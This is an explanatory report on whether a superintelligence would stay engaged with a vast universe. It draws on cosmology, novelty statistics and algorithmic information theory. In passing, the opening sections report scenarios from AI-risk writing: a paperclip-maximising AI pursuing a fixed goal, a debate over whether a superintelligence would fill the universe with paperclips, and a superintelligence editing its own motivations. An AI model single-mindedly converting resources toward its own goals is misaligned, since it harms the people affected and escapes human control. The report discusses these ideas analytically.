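# Whether a superintelligence would find a very large universe interesting enough to stay engaged with it

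## What is being asked

For several decades, physicists, philosophers and futurists have asked what a mind far more capable than any human would do with a universe as large as this one, and whether it would ever run out of things to learn. More space may not mean more to discover. Suppose one region of space holds a billion barren planets, nearly identical in size and composition, and another holds a single planet with a good public library. The first region is far larger by volume, mass or number of objects, but a visitor who came to learn would do better in the second.

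After surveying a few hundred of the planets, a competent geologist could describe the next one before landing on it. The boulders would lie in different places on each planet, but she could learn nothing about one planet from where they lie on another. *In Praise of Boredom*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), similarly argues that playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time would be repetitive even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly each round. Books differ in a way that is more useful to a reader, who can't predict the tenth book from the first nine but will often understand it more easily for having read them.

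This report examines the claim that size alone does not make a universe complex, or engaging for a superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task). The example of the planets and the library illustrates the claim but does not establish it. The example assumes that the planets are alike, but real planets vary, and a billion of them might include a few surprises that a sample of several hundred would miss. A large universe also has room for many libraries.

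### Three questions

The claim bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Does a larger universe contain more that is new? This concerns what is out there, for example whether the billionth galaxy differs from the others in any way that an observer could not have worked out from them.
2. Could a finite mind keep learning from it? A mind with limited memory and time might stop learning because it had mastered everything within reach. It might also stop because what remained was too hard for it, or too big to hold.
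3. Would a superintelligence want to? That depends on its motives, and neither the size of the universe nor the capacity of the mind settles it.

A woman moves from a village to a city with a library of two million books. The city contains more that is new to her than the village did. She could not read most of the books in a lifetime, and she could not follow some of them without years of training. She may also not want to read them, since she moved for a job and spends her evenings in the garden.

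A mind might stay busy in a universe it had nothing left to learn from. *In Praise of Boredom* describes an AI whose only final goal (something it wants for its own sake) is to make paperclips. Early on, it would work hard to find better methods. As further thinking brought smaller gains, it would think less and manufacture more, repeating the best method it knew. Conversely, a superintelligence with a great appetite for novelty might find the galaxies dull and stay absorbed in mathematics, or in games and art of its own making. It would value a large universe mostly as a supply of matter and energy to think with, rather than as a place to explore.

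### The terms

A superintelligence is a mind that would outdo the best physicists, lawyers and novelists, as well as the best chess players, by a wide margin. There is no everyday example. A chess engine beats every human player but doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. The term implies nothing about what such a mind feels or wants.

*Novelty* is what an observer has not met before and could not have predicted from what it has met. Tomorrow's sunrise is a new event, but it isn't novel to anyone with an almanac, whereas next week's lottery numbers are novel to everybody. Novelty therefore depends on the observer's experience and ability to generalise. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) imagines someone who has worked out the ordinary Rubik's Cube and then meets a larger, four-dimensional version. A human would see a totally new problem, but a much better generaliser would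 recognise one it had already solved. The same collection of objects would therefore be less novel to a superintelligence than to a person. Yudkowsky adds that such a mind would tire quickly of human-level challenges, though this does not mean that it would tire quickly of everything.

*Interest* is the degree to which an observer can still learn from something. Lottery numbers are always novel, but their interest is zero because an observer can't learn anything about the next draw from earlier ones. The alphabet also has zero interest for an adult who has known it for decades, while a foreign language has high interest for a student in the third month of lessons. *In Praise of Boredom* combines novelty and interest by counting something as novel only if it has a learnable element that earlier insights do not cover. Keeping them separate is useful here because a universe can contain endless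 unpredictable detail, like the positions of the boulders, that holds almost no interest.

*Engagement* is continued voluntary attention and effort, whatever feeling goes with it. Someone who stays up late to finish a jigsaw is engaged, and so is someone who takes no pleasure in the household accounts but does them every Sunday because she wants them done.

*Boredom* is a state in which an agent loses interest in an activity because it has stopped teaching or rewarding the agent. The jigsaw will probably cause it by the fifth time through. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou defines boredom by its function, as an alarm that signals when a situation falls short of the agent's expectations for engagement, followed by a push to do something else. On this account, anything with both the alarm and the push has boredom, including a machine.

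*Boringness* is a property of the activity or the world itself. Copying out a telephone directory is boring in this sense even when the clerk doing it is cheerful.

### Why boredom and boringness come apart

Everyday examples suggest that boredom depends only loosely on the activity. Philosophy Now points out that one person can be bored in a waiting room while another happily daydreams. Repeating one action on an assembly line is a standard example of tedium, yet people choose jigsaws and paint-by-numbers as hobbies even though they are repetitive too.

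A more extreme case comes from Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer has rewired his brain so that he exults in carving chair legs, even after hundreds of thousands of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the novel in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life in a world where technology has solved every practical problem. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Calum Chace writes that Peer is not remotely bored, but his life is profoundly boring. Chace takes Bostrom's general point to be that people with full control over their mental states could abolish boredom but not boringness.

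A superintelligence could presumably edit itself in the same way. If so, asking whether it would get bored may tell us little, because it would get bored only if it or its makers had left it able to. The edit would not settle whether it still had anything to learn from the universe.

One can doubt that boringness is a property of the activity itself. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as the pay and status keep coming, and suspected Yudkowsky of describing his own taste. That seems a fair objection to the view that a repetitive life must be a bad one. It is a weaker objection to the descriptive notion, because how much the next chair leg can teach Peer depends on what he already knows, not on how he feels about chair legs. Yudkowsky does allow that standards of sameness can vary. Aliens with a stricter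 standard than the human one might look at one day of one human life and ignore the rest of the civilisation.

### Where the question came from

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) replied to the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it also seems. Dyson held that nobody can calculate the universe's long-range future in detail without including the effects of life and intelligence, and that doing so raises questions about what intelligent life would value. In a passage quoted in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not* (Overbye, 2002), he wrote that if his view of the future was correct, physics and astronomy are inexhaustible and there will always be new worlds to explore.

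Dyson was still confident in 1993, when the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him. According to Horgan's Scientific American article *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, Dyson relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions that those axioms cannot answer. Mathematics is therefore open-ended, and since the laws of physics are mathematical, Dyson thought it plausible that physics is open-ended too. The step from mathematics to physics is more a hope than a proof. Even if it holds, the argument gives no particular reason to think that extra galaxies would add to the supply of questions.

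Yudkowsky posed the question in roughly its present form on 25 January 2002, when he asked how much fun there is in the universe, how the available fun depends on intelligence, whether eternal life will be boring, and whether we will ever run out of fun. *Singularity Fun Theory* responds to the fears that a very capable mind would generalise so well that all problems looked the same, and that a mind able to inspect its own workings would see only mechanical repetition. Yudkowsky's reply relies on what he calls fun space, the set of activities that a given mind could find new and worthwhile. The subject later became known as *Fun Theory*, and the Less Wrong forum's entry under that title gives one reason why people cared about it: opponents of life extension routinely present endless boredom as a conclusive argument.

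A popular version of the worry concerns only the machine. In *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?*, the blogger James Wallace Harris (2015) guesses that a machine two to ten times smarter than a human might still want better telescopes and particle accelerators. At around ten or twenty-five times, he thinks, it would comprehend the universe and get bored. It might then look for other universes, take up art, sit and contemplate, or switch itself off. Harris gives no basis for these multipliers, but his argument has three clear steps: reality has limits, a large enough mind will reach them, and it will then lose interest. These steps correspond to the three questions above, and any one of them could fail even if the others held. Several of his readers disputed the last step, arguing that a machine could reprogram itself not to be bored or turn its emotions off at will. Another mentioned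 the starship minds in Iain M. Banks's novels, which design universes in their spare time.

Moral Universe's *Pity the Machine* is gloomier. It imagines a superintelligence that models every atom and finds that the universe is a giant game of tic-tac-toe, already solved. The essay also stresses that some problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle them. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because a mind that still faces unanswered questions has not solved the universe.

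Other writers expect the opposite. In *Maximum Curiosity Part 8*, the futurist Thomas Frey (2026) describes an AI that must pursue maximum curiosity and maximum truthfulness while improving its own methods. Every answer raises further questions, and its demand for computing power grows without bound. But Frey instructs the AI never to accept an incomplete explanation, so his scenario assumes that it is insatiable and offers little evidence about whether the universe would reward the search.

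Bostrom is closer to the pessimists. In a passage of *Deep Utopia* quoted on steve.blog (2024), he predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then decline, because the most important discoveries may already have been made. The reviewer thinks this is plainly false, arguing that each idea recombines earlier ones and so the number of possible ideas is unlimited. Both could be right, since there could be endless new ideas but few important ones.

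The third question now comes up in arguments about safety. In Shapira's 2026 debate *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, a guest called Lumpenspace maintains that a superintelligence will never fill the universe with paperclips, because it will not have boring goals. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that an AI will not feel boredom by default, and that one that did would not be bored by the things that bore humans. Elon Musk has suggested that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system (Fortune, 2023).

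### What different kinds of evidence can bear on

Each kind of evidence addresses only part of the question. Cosmology can help estimate how many places there are to visit and how much one region is likely to differ from another. Information theory can distinguish the size of a universe from the amount of information in it, for instance by using algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Formal theories of curiosity specify when a particular learner can still learn something from a stream of data. Mathematics bears on whether a finite mind could run out of problems even if it never studied the outside world. Thought experiments about endless lives test what people would consider a stale life, but they rely on human intuitions. Studies of human boredom show what triggers it and how people respond, but applying those findings to machines requires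 a further argument. Researchers can enlarge simulated worlds or run them for longer and check whether new kinds of things keep appearing. Experiments with AI agents show what existing machines do when their designers reward them for seeking novelty, or when nobody has given them a task.

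## What more space adds, according to cosmology and statistics

How much novelty a larger universe offers a mind depends on how much of it the mind could visit or see, and on how much the distant parts differ from the nearby ones. Astronomers have good measurements of both for the part of the universe within view, but they rely on theory for the rest.

### How much universe there is

The observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us. The reachable universe is the smaller region that something leaving now could ever reach. They differ because the expansion of space is speeding up. Beyond a certain distance, the space between a traveller and her destination grows faster than she could cross it, even at the speed of light.

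In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) works out where these limits lie under the standard model of cosmology and describes some less familiar ones.

| Region | Radius today, in billions of light-years | Galaxies, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Near enough to visit and still report back to Earth | 8.2 | 2 billion |
| Reachable | 16.5 | 20 billion |
| Observable now | 46.4 | 400 billion |
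| Observable from Earth, given unlimited time | 62.9 | 1 trillion |
| Observable by travellers from Earth, taken together | 79.4 | 2 trillion |

The last two counts assume the same density of galaxies in the larger volumes. The reachable universe holds no more than about a twentieth of the galaxies now within view, and roughly three more become unreachable every year. Ord estimates that a civilisation limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at nearly the speed of light.

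A mind that only wants to learn could use telescopes to study regions its probes could not reach, and it could see further by moving the telescopes. A journey of 50 million light-years to the Virgo cluster would eventually bring into view about 2.5 billion galaxies that will never be visible from Earth. But an observer can see only the early part of a distant galaxy's history, however long it waits. For a galaxy halfway to the edge of what will ever be visible from Earth, that part is the first 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

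Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. He bases his galaxy counts on a 2016 estimate of how densely galaxies fill present-day space, and he warns that astronomers may have missed many small, faint galaxies. In *SKYSURF IX*, Tompkins, Driver and Robotham (2025) added up the light of galaxies in archived Hubble images and other surveys, and compared the total with separate limits on the background glow of the sky. The comparison leaves very little room for other diffuse light from outside the Milky Way, so any missing galaxies, even if numerous, should add little to the total starlight and probably not many stars.

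The distances in the table assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant strength, which is now in dispute. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes results from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Its first three years of data suggest that the acceleration is decreasing. The cosmologist George Efstathiou says the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at only 1 in 50,000, but he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. By Ord's analysis, a modest change in dark energy would still leave a finite number of reachable galaxies. If the acceleration stopped altogether, a traveller could keep reaching new galaxies without limit, although most of their matter might have decayed before she arrived. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse,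 which would cut every journey short.

Nobody knows how much space lies beyond the observable universe. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a 2011 estimate, at 99% confidence, that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. The paper's author knew of no cosmologist who had proposed an upper limit. Nautilus treats infinite space as a reasonable default, since there is no evidence of an edge or of space closing on itself. Observation may never settle the question. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* points out that no signal can reach us from beyond the horizon, which limits what anyone can establish about the universe's shape on the largest scales.

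### How alike distant regions are

As far as astronomers can tell, the laws of nature are the same in distant galaxies as in nearby ones. Large enough regions also look similar in their contents. Over short distances the universe is lumpy, with clusters of galaxies in some places and great voids in others. Ord writes that the lumps begin to average out at a radius of about 300 million light-years. At that size, the typical variation in mass between spheres drawn around random points falls below the average mass, though the spheres can still differ considerably. Spheres five times as wide each contain more than a hundred superclusters, the largest groupings of galaxies, and are much more alike.

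The reachable universe has about 166,000 times the volume of one of the smaller spheres. Astrophysicists suspect that every large enough region holds roughly the same proportions of the common elements, compounds, stars, black holes and galaxies. If so, an astronomer who had studied a few hundred regions thoroughly could describe the next one fairly well before seeing it.

A larger universe is more likely to contain at least one example of something very rare. Suppose that some object, perhaps a planet with a civilisation on it, occurs on average once per trillion galaxies. The chance of finding at least one would be about 2% in the reachable universe and about 33% in the observable universe, and among ten trillion galaxies it would be close to certain. Nobody knows how often life arises, so it is hard to say whether extra galaxies make this kind of difference in the real universe. If the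 rate were one per hundred galaxies, a traveller would find an example early, and the remaining billions of galaxies would supply more.

### Would an infinite universe repeat itself?

If space is infinite, exploring more of it may eventually reveal no new arrangements of matter. In *Many worlds in one*, Garriga and Vilenkin argue that an infinite universe contains infinitely many exact copies of everything we can see, including us.

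1. Take a region the size of the observable universe. Follow it from the time when space became transparent, about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, to the present.
2. Divide the region into small cells of space and time. In each cell, note the average energy, charge and similar quantities, rounded to the nearest of a set of values. A complete list of these values is one history of the region.
3. In classical physics the cells could be as small as one liked and the values as exact, so there would be infinitely many histories. Quantum mechanics sets a limit. Histories that are too much alike interfere with each other and no longer count as separate alternatives.
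4. A region of finite size and age has finitely many cells. If energy and the other quantities stay within bounds, each cell has finitely many possible values. The number of distinguishable histories is then finite too.
5. Most versions of inflation, the theory that space went through a burst of extremely fast expansion before the hot Big Bang, imply that the space we live in is infinite. It therefore contains infinitely many regions of this size.
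6. Random quantum events set the starting conditions in each region, and distant regions develop independently. Every history with more than zero probability therefore occurs in infinitely many regions.

Garriga and Vilenkin estimate that the finite number in step 4 is at most about e^(10^244), or less than e^(10^150) if the cells are the size of atoms. In *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011), Vilenkin estimates that such a region could be in about e^(10^122) distinct states at any one moment. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, qualify the last step by noting that an infinite universe could conceivably contain some possible history only a few times, but that the probability of this is zero.

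Infinite space alone is not enough for the argument, though popular accounts often assume it is. Vilenkin points out that an infinite universe might consist of one galaxy repeated endlessly. The argument also needs random starting conditions and a finite number of possible states. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (Soler Gil and Alfonseca, 2013) makes a similar point against an earlier argument by Ellis and Brundrit, which relied on classical physics. Classical physics allows more possible histories than there are planets, even when both are infinite, so every planet could have a history of its own.

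Garriga and Vilenkin admit that their argument is far from a rigorous proof, and Soler Gil and Alfonseca dispute nearly every premise. They regard infinite space as an unpromising conjecture, because infinities in physical theories have tended to disappear as the theories improved. They object that the cells require space to be grainy, which nobody has detected, and that the treatment of histories relies on a contested interpretation of quantum mechanics. They also dispute the assumption that energy is bounded, because gravity allows density to rise without limit, as it may do inside black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin treat all extreme densities as a single value. The critics reply that every history passed through an extreme state at the Big Bang, and that the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way affects our own history. They also suggest that the number of possible values might keep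 growing as space expands, so that histories keep diverging forever.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Garriga and Vilenkin begin their histories after the Big Bang and compare them only up to the present, which makes the objections about the Big Bang and endless expansion much weaker. Their second argument for step 4 uses a conjectured limit on the entropy of a finite region. Such a limit would allow the region only finitely many quantum states, without sorting energies into ranges. The premise of infinite space is harder to defend because it concerns places nobody can observe.

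Even if the argument succeeds, no traveller is likely to come across a repeat. All the travellers who could ever leave Earth would together see about five times the volume of the observable universe. Five regions drawn from something like exp(10^122) possibilities would almost certainly all be different. Constant dark energy would also prevent people from travelling to other regions and comparing histories, which Garriga and Vilenkin thought might one day be possible. Repetition would therefore limit how much there is to see in an infinite universe, but the limit is far too high to affect anyone. Whether the copies would add any value is a separate, ethical question.

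Some regions might also have different physical laws. Vilenkin describes inflation as endlessly producing bubble universes, and string theory allows as many as 10^500 kinds, each with its own particles and constants of nature. A second set of physical laws would be new to a physicist in a way that another galaxy would not. The edge of our bubble recedes too fast for anyone to reach. Astronomers can at most hope to find a round spot in the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, where another bubble once collided with ours.

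### How often a survey breaks a record

For the part of the universe within reach, some simple statistics can give a better idea of what more space adds. Imagine a survey that measures the brightness of one star after another, and counts a record whenever a star outshines all the earlier ones. Suppose that the stars are independent draws from a single distribution, and that no two are exactly equal. The brightest of the first n stars is equally likely to sit anywhere in the order, so the chance that it comes last is 1/n. This is also the chance that the nth star sets a record. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances:

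1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

For 10^22 stars, in the middle of Ord's range, a survey would produce about 51 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Around 26 of them would come from the first 100 billion stars, which might all belong to one large galaxy. A survey a hundred times larger would add only ln 100, or about 4.6, more records on average. At any point, the survey has to double in size to have an even chance of producing another record.

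At this rate, uncertainty about the size of the universe makes very little difference. The top of Ord's range for the number of stars is a hundred times the bottom, which makes a difference of 4.6 records. Going from the reachable universe to the observable one, which has twenty times as many galaxies, would add three.

The result holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it depends on the other assumptions. If the survey moved into regions where stars tended to be brighter, astronomers would find record-breaking stars more often. Something like this happens in practice, because astronomers see more distant galaxies at a younger age. An astronomer who could guess where the brightest stars were would look there first and set most of her records early. If physics limits how bright a star can be, the expected number of records stays the same, but later records beat earlier ones by tiny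 amounts.

Stars also have many attributes besides brightness. A survey that tracked 1,000 of them separately would find, on average, about 51,000 records among 10^22 stars, and a hundredfold expansion would add about 4,600. The total is larger than for brightness alone, but it grows just as slowly in proportion.

Counting unusual combinations makes more of a difference. Suppose a star counts as notable if no star surveyed earlier beats it on every attribute at once. With two independent attributes, a survey of 10^22 stars should yield about 1,300 notable stars. With ten, it should yield more than 30 billion, and a survey a hundred times larger would more than double that number. The number of notable stars depends much more on how many attributes the observer compares than on how many stars there are.

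### When one discovery leads to another

Records concern attributes that the observer already knows how to measure. A survey might also turn up new kinds of thing, and there is no general reason for kinds to accumulate as slowly as records do. In many collections they follow Heaps' law, under which the number of different kinds grows as a power of the number of items examined:

D ∝ n^β, with β less than 1

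New kinds of things keep appearing, but less and less often. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues estimated the exponent β from several large records of human activity.

| Data | What counts as new | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 English texts from Project Gutenberg | First appearance of a word | 0.45 |
| Listening histories of 1,000 Last.fm users, by artist | First listen to an artist | 0.56 |
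| The same listening histories, by song | First listen to a song | 0.68 |
| English Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 |
| Delicious, a bookmarking site | First use of a descriptive tag | 0.78 |

Samuel Butler's prose translation of the *Odyssey* is a convenient example because its fitted exponent is 0.50, which means the number of different words grows with the square root of the text's length. It contains 131,444 words, of which 6,363 are different. The formula implies that about one word in 41 is new by the end. If the same pattern continued through a text a hundred times as long, the number of different words would increase tenfold, to about 64,000, and only one word in 413 would be new by the end. That is a small gain for a hundred times the reading, though much better than 4.6 extra records.

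Although Wikipedia editors as a group show the usual slowdown, the individual editors whom Tria and colleagues examined edited new pages at a nearly steady rate, so the number of different pages grew almost in proportion to the number of edits. One editor made 937,852 edits to 716,418 different pages. Wikipedia is so large that one person can keep finding unfamiliar pages for as long as she cares to edit.

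Tria and colleagues use an urn of coloured balls to explain how such patterns arise. At the start, every ball has a different colour. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, she also adds ν + 1 balls in colours that the urn has never held. The extra copies represent reinforcement, the tendency to return to what is familiar, and the new colours represent triggering, in which one discovery makes others possible. For example, a listener who enjoys a song may play it again or look for other music by the same artist.

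The growth formula follows from counting the balls. Suppose that the urn began with N₀ balls, and that D different colours have come up in n draws. Each new colour uses up one unseen ball and brings in ν + 1 more, so the urn now holds N₀ + νD unseen balls. In total it holds N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρn. The chance that the next draw is new is the number of unseen balls divided by the total. After many draws the starting number N₀ hardly matters, which leaves

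dD/dn ≈ νD / ((ν + 1)D + ρn)

When ρ is larger than ν, reinforcement outweighs triggering. D becomes small compared with n, the right-hand side approaches (ν/ρ)(D/n), and the number of colours grows as n^(ν/ρ). With ρ = 8 and ν = 4, the exponent is 0.5, as in Butler's *Odyssey*. When ν is larger than ρ, triggering outweighs reinforcement, and the number of colours grows in proportion to n. With ν = 8 and ρ = 4, four in every nine draws keep producing new colours indefinitely. When ρ and ν are equal, D grows as n/log n, only slightly slower than n.

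Tria and colleagues also looked for signs of triggering. If one novelty leads to another, related items should come in bursts, and they did. For example, songs by the same artist were more tightly clustered in the listening histories than in randomly shuffled copies. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because the data show only what people did, not everything they might have done.

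The exponent alone is weaker evidence. Tria, Loreto and Servedio (*Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion*, 2018) note that Heaps' law can also arise from random sampling of a fixed collection, provided the collection has an endless list of ever rarer kinds whose frequencies follow a suitable power law. Proportional growth does not require triggering either. Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (*Dynamics on expanding spaces*, 2017) review an older model by Herbert Simon in which each new item has the same chance of being a new kind, whatever came before it.

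### Surveying what exists and building on it

A survey does not create new kinds of star, so how the count of kinds grows depends on what already exists. If there are only a few thousand kinds, the survey will find nearly all of them and the count will level off. If there are ever rarer kinds without end, the count can keep rising. Nobody knows which is true of the universe, but shared physical laws and similar proportions of common objects seem to suggest that the count grows slowly after the first few galaxies.

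Building works differently, because each result becomes material for the next. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "the adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists, and it grows as people explore it. Tria and colleagues use online video sharing to show that the order of discovery matters, since it could not have caught on when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. A builder can also have far more options than a universe has room for. A series of 266 coin tosses has about as many possible outcomes as the observable universe has atoms, roughly 10^80. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) argues similarly that those atoms could only ever form a small share of all possible objects. A mind that builds could therefore have plenty of new things to make in a single solar system.

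Surveying and building overlap in practice. Astronomers first noticed pulsars, which are rapidly spinning dead stars, in 1967, only after building a new radio telescope. A mind that kept improving its instruments and theories might keep finding new kinds of object in a sky it had already surveyed. Inhabited planets, if there are others, would also combine the two activities, because a visitor would be surveying what each planet's inhabitants had built over their own long history. Ten such planets might offer nearly ten times as much that was new as one, unlike ten barren ones.

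Counting kinds of things does not measure how interesting they are. Tria and colleagues counted "tree" and "trees" as different words, so a reader who knew "tree" would add a novelty to the count on meeting "trees" but learn almost nothing. They counted the verb "saw" and the carpenter's tool as the same word, so a reader who knew only the verb might learn about the tool without adding to the count. A star that breaks the brightness record by a millionth of a percent counts as much as one that doubles it. A computer that printed long random strings of letters would produce more new "words" than any library, but they would be useless to a learner.

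## How size differs from information and from structure

Suppose a surveyor had to write a complete catalogue of a billion barren planets. If the planets were exact copies of one another, she could describe one in full and add that there were a billion of them. If the boulders lay differently on each planet, she would need a billion separate maps. Information theory can measure the difference between the two catalogues. It shows that even a huge universe could contain very little information, and also that a visitor could have nothing to learn from a universe full of it.

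### The shortest description

The algorithmic information in an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object exactly. In *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1996) compares two long strings. A billion random bits contain about a billion bits of algorithmic information, because a program can do little better than include the whole string, whereas a billion zeroes contain very little, because a short program can print a zero a billion times.

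The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a programmer can always add a translator from one language to another, and the translator has the same length whatever the object is. A more serious problem is that no method finds the shortest program in every case. Trying all programs in order of length fails because some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which ones. Researchers therefore estimate algorithmic information with compression programs such as gzip, which can only overestimate it.

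Copies add almost nothing. If a program can output one planet, a slightly longer program can output N identical planets, because the only extra thing it needs is the number N. Writing N in binary takes about log₂ N digits, so

information in N copies ≈ information in one copy + log₂ N

A billion copies take about 30 bits more than one copy, and 10^22 copies take about 73 bits more.

Random bits, by contrast, almost always add their full length to the shortest description. There are 2^N strings of N bits but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs shorter than N − 10 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

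The passage of time also adds very little in a deterministic world, where the state at one moment fixes every later state. A program can contain the laws, the starting state and the time t, and calculate forward from there:

information in the state at time t ≤ laws + starting state + t + a small constant

The universe is about 8 × 10^60 Planck times old (a Planck time is about 5 × 10^−44 seconds), a number that takes only 203 bits to write. The calculation might take longer than anyone could wait, but Tegmark notes that algorithmic information depends on a program's length, not its running time. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a simulated evolution with 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth. However intricate the winning organism is, it contains no more algorithmic information than the program that specified the contest.

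### The Library of Babel

Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line, in an alphabet of 25 symbols that includes the blank space. Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, calculates that each book has 1,312,000 characters and that there are 25^1,312,000 books. This number has about 1.8 million digits, and the observable universe has room for only a minute fraction of the books.

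The instruction "print every string of 1,312,000 characters in this alphabet" describes the whole library, but most of the individual books have no description that short. Each character is one of 25 symbols, so it takes log₂ 25, or about 4.64, bits to specify. A typical book therefore contains about 6.1 million bits of information, even though it is gibberish.

One book can contain more information than the library it belongs to, because a program for a single book has to specify which book to print. Häggström imagines a visitor who needs the first letter of a book to choose the right building, the second letter to choose the floor, and so on. The book's full address is therefore its entire text.

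The library contains *Hamlet* and every misprinted version of it. About 31 million other books differ from any given book by a single character. A reader would learn far more in an ordinary public library, where somebody has already chosen the books, even though those books contain less information per page than gibberish does, because English has patterns that a compression program can exploit.

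### Could the universe be as simple as the library?

*Complexity and Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to physics. A program that output the whole universe, including every branch of quantum reality, would need only the laws of physics. Their equations might take 500 bits, though that figure is a guess. A program that output only the Earth would be much longer, because it would also have to specify the Earth's location in the universe.

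Tegmark had worked out a more detailed version of this argument, which assumes that the universe began in a state so symmetrical that it was easy to describe. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly even and motionless spread of matter, so the starting state was a superposition, a combination of many slightly different arrangements. Gravity then amplified the differences, since denser regions pull in more matter. The superposition now includes arrangements that differ on a large scale, such as one with the Earth here and another with the Earth a metre further north.

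Under the no-collapse, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, all of these arrangements still exist. Large objects constantly interact with the light and matter around them, and this process, called decoherence, in practice stops the arrangements from interfering with each other, so each observer sees only one. The complete quantum state remains as easy to describe as it was at the start, since a program needs only the starting state and the equation that governs how it changes. But to describe a single arrangement, a program has to distinguish it from all the others, which takes an enormous amount of information.

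Tegmark gives the example of a physicist, Angélica, who prepares n atoms so that each is equally likely to be measured as spin up or spin down. She measures them all, writing 1 for up and 0 for down. If n is a thousand, her string takes about a thousand bits to describe. Across all the branches, versions of Angélica have written every possible string, and a single line describes the full set, as with the Library of Babel.

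The argument fails if measurements really leave only one outcome, chosen at random. The universe would then gain one bit of information for each atom that Angélica measured. The argument also requires a simple beginning, which Tegmark assumes rather than shows. The cosmologist Sean Carroll, who favours the no-collapse interpretation, gave a similar account in a 2025 episode of his podcast *Mindscape*. He explained that in models with inflation, the early quantum state was exactly smooth, and the blotches in the cosmic microwave background belong to one branch of that state.

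In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (2001), the astronomer Milan Ćirković raised four objections. One is that science studies the information observers meet within their own branch, and the amount of that information is definite and large whatever the total may be. This does not contradict Tegmark, but it is the most important objection for a mind exploring space, because a traveller moves through a single branch, and a short description of all the branches together would not tell her what she will find at the next star.

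Another objection is that Tegmark needs the branches to be completely separate, because links between them could hold a great deal of information. Ćirković cites a proposed experiment that would look for such links with a trapped ion. Yet he allows that the total information might stay small even with extra terms linking the branches, as long as the underlying equation is deterministic. He also objects that Tegmark's picture is incompatible with Stephen Hawking's proposal that black holes destroy information when they evaporate. Much the same reply seems to apply here, since a fixed rule about what disappears could be short. Hawking also abandoned the proposal in 2004.

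The last objection is that, if Tegmark is right, nobody ever creates new information. The starting state would already have contained every painting by Bruegel and every sentence of Plato, in the useless way that the Library of Babel contains them. Ćirković admits he cannot refute this on physical grounds and relies instead on the poor record of earlier theories that tried to reduce everything to a few principles, which is a weak reason for suspicion.

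This debate matters much less to an explorer than one might expect, because she sees random outcomes with or without collapse. If starting conditions vary randomly from place to place, a region twice as large contains about twice as much information, but most of that information may not be worth having. Tegmark notes that cosmologists usually describe the density of the early universe with a single function, which gives the correlation between the densities at two points a certain distance apart. An astronomer who knew this function would know the pattern, and the remaining information would tell her where each lump of matter happened to be.

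### Measuring structure

Random noise has the most algorithmic information, so researchers have looked for measures that give low scores to both noise and simple repetition. Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette review several in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014).

Sophistication, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, splits the description of an object into two parts. One part is a rule that defines a set of similar objects, and the other says which member of the set is meant. For a string x and a set S that contains it, the two parts together must be almost as short as the best description of x:

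K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

Here K is the length of the shortest program, |S| is the number of strings in the set, and c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) that meets this condition, which is the length of the rule without the random detail. A random string has low sophistication because it is an ordinary member of the set of all strings of its length, which has a very short rule. A string of zeroes also has low sophistication, because the set containing only that string has a short rule. A shelf of English books seems to need a longer rule, covering vocabulary and grammar, before the remaining choices look random.

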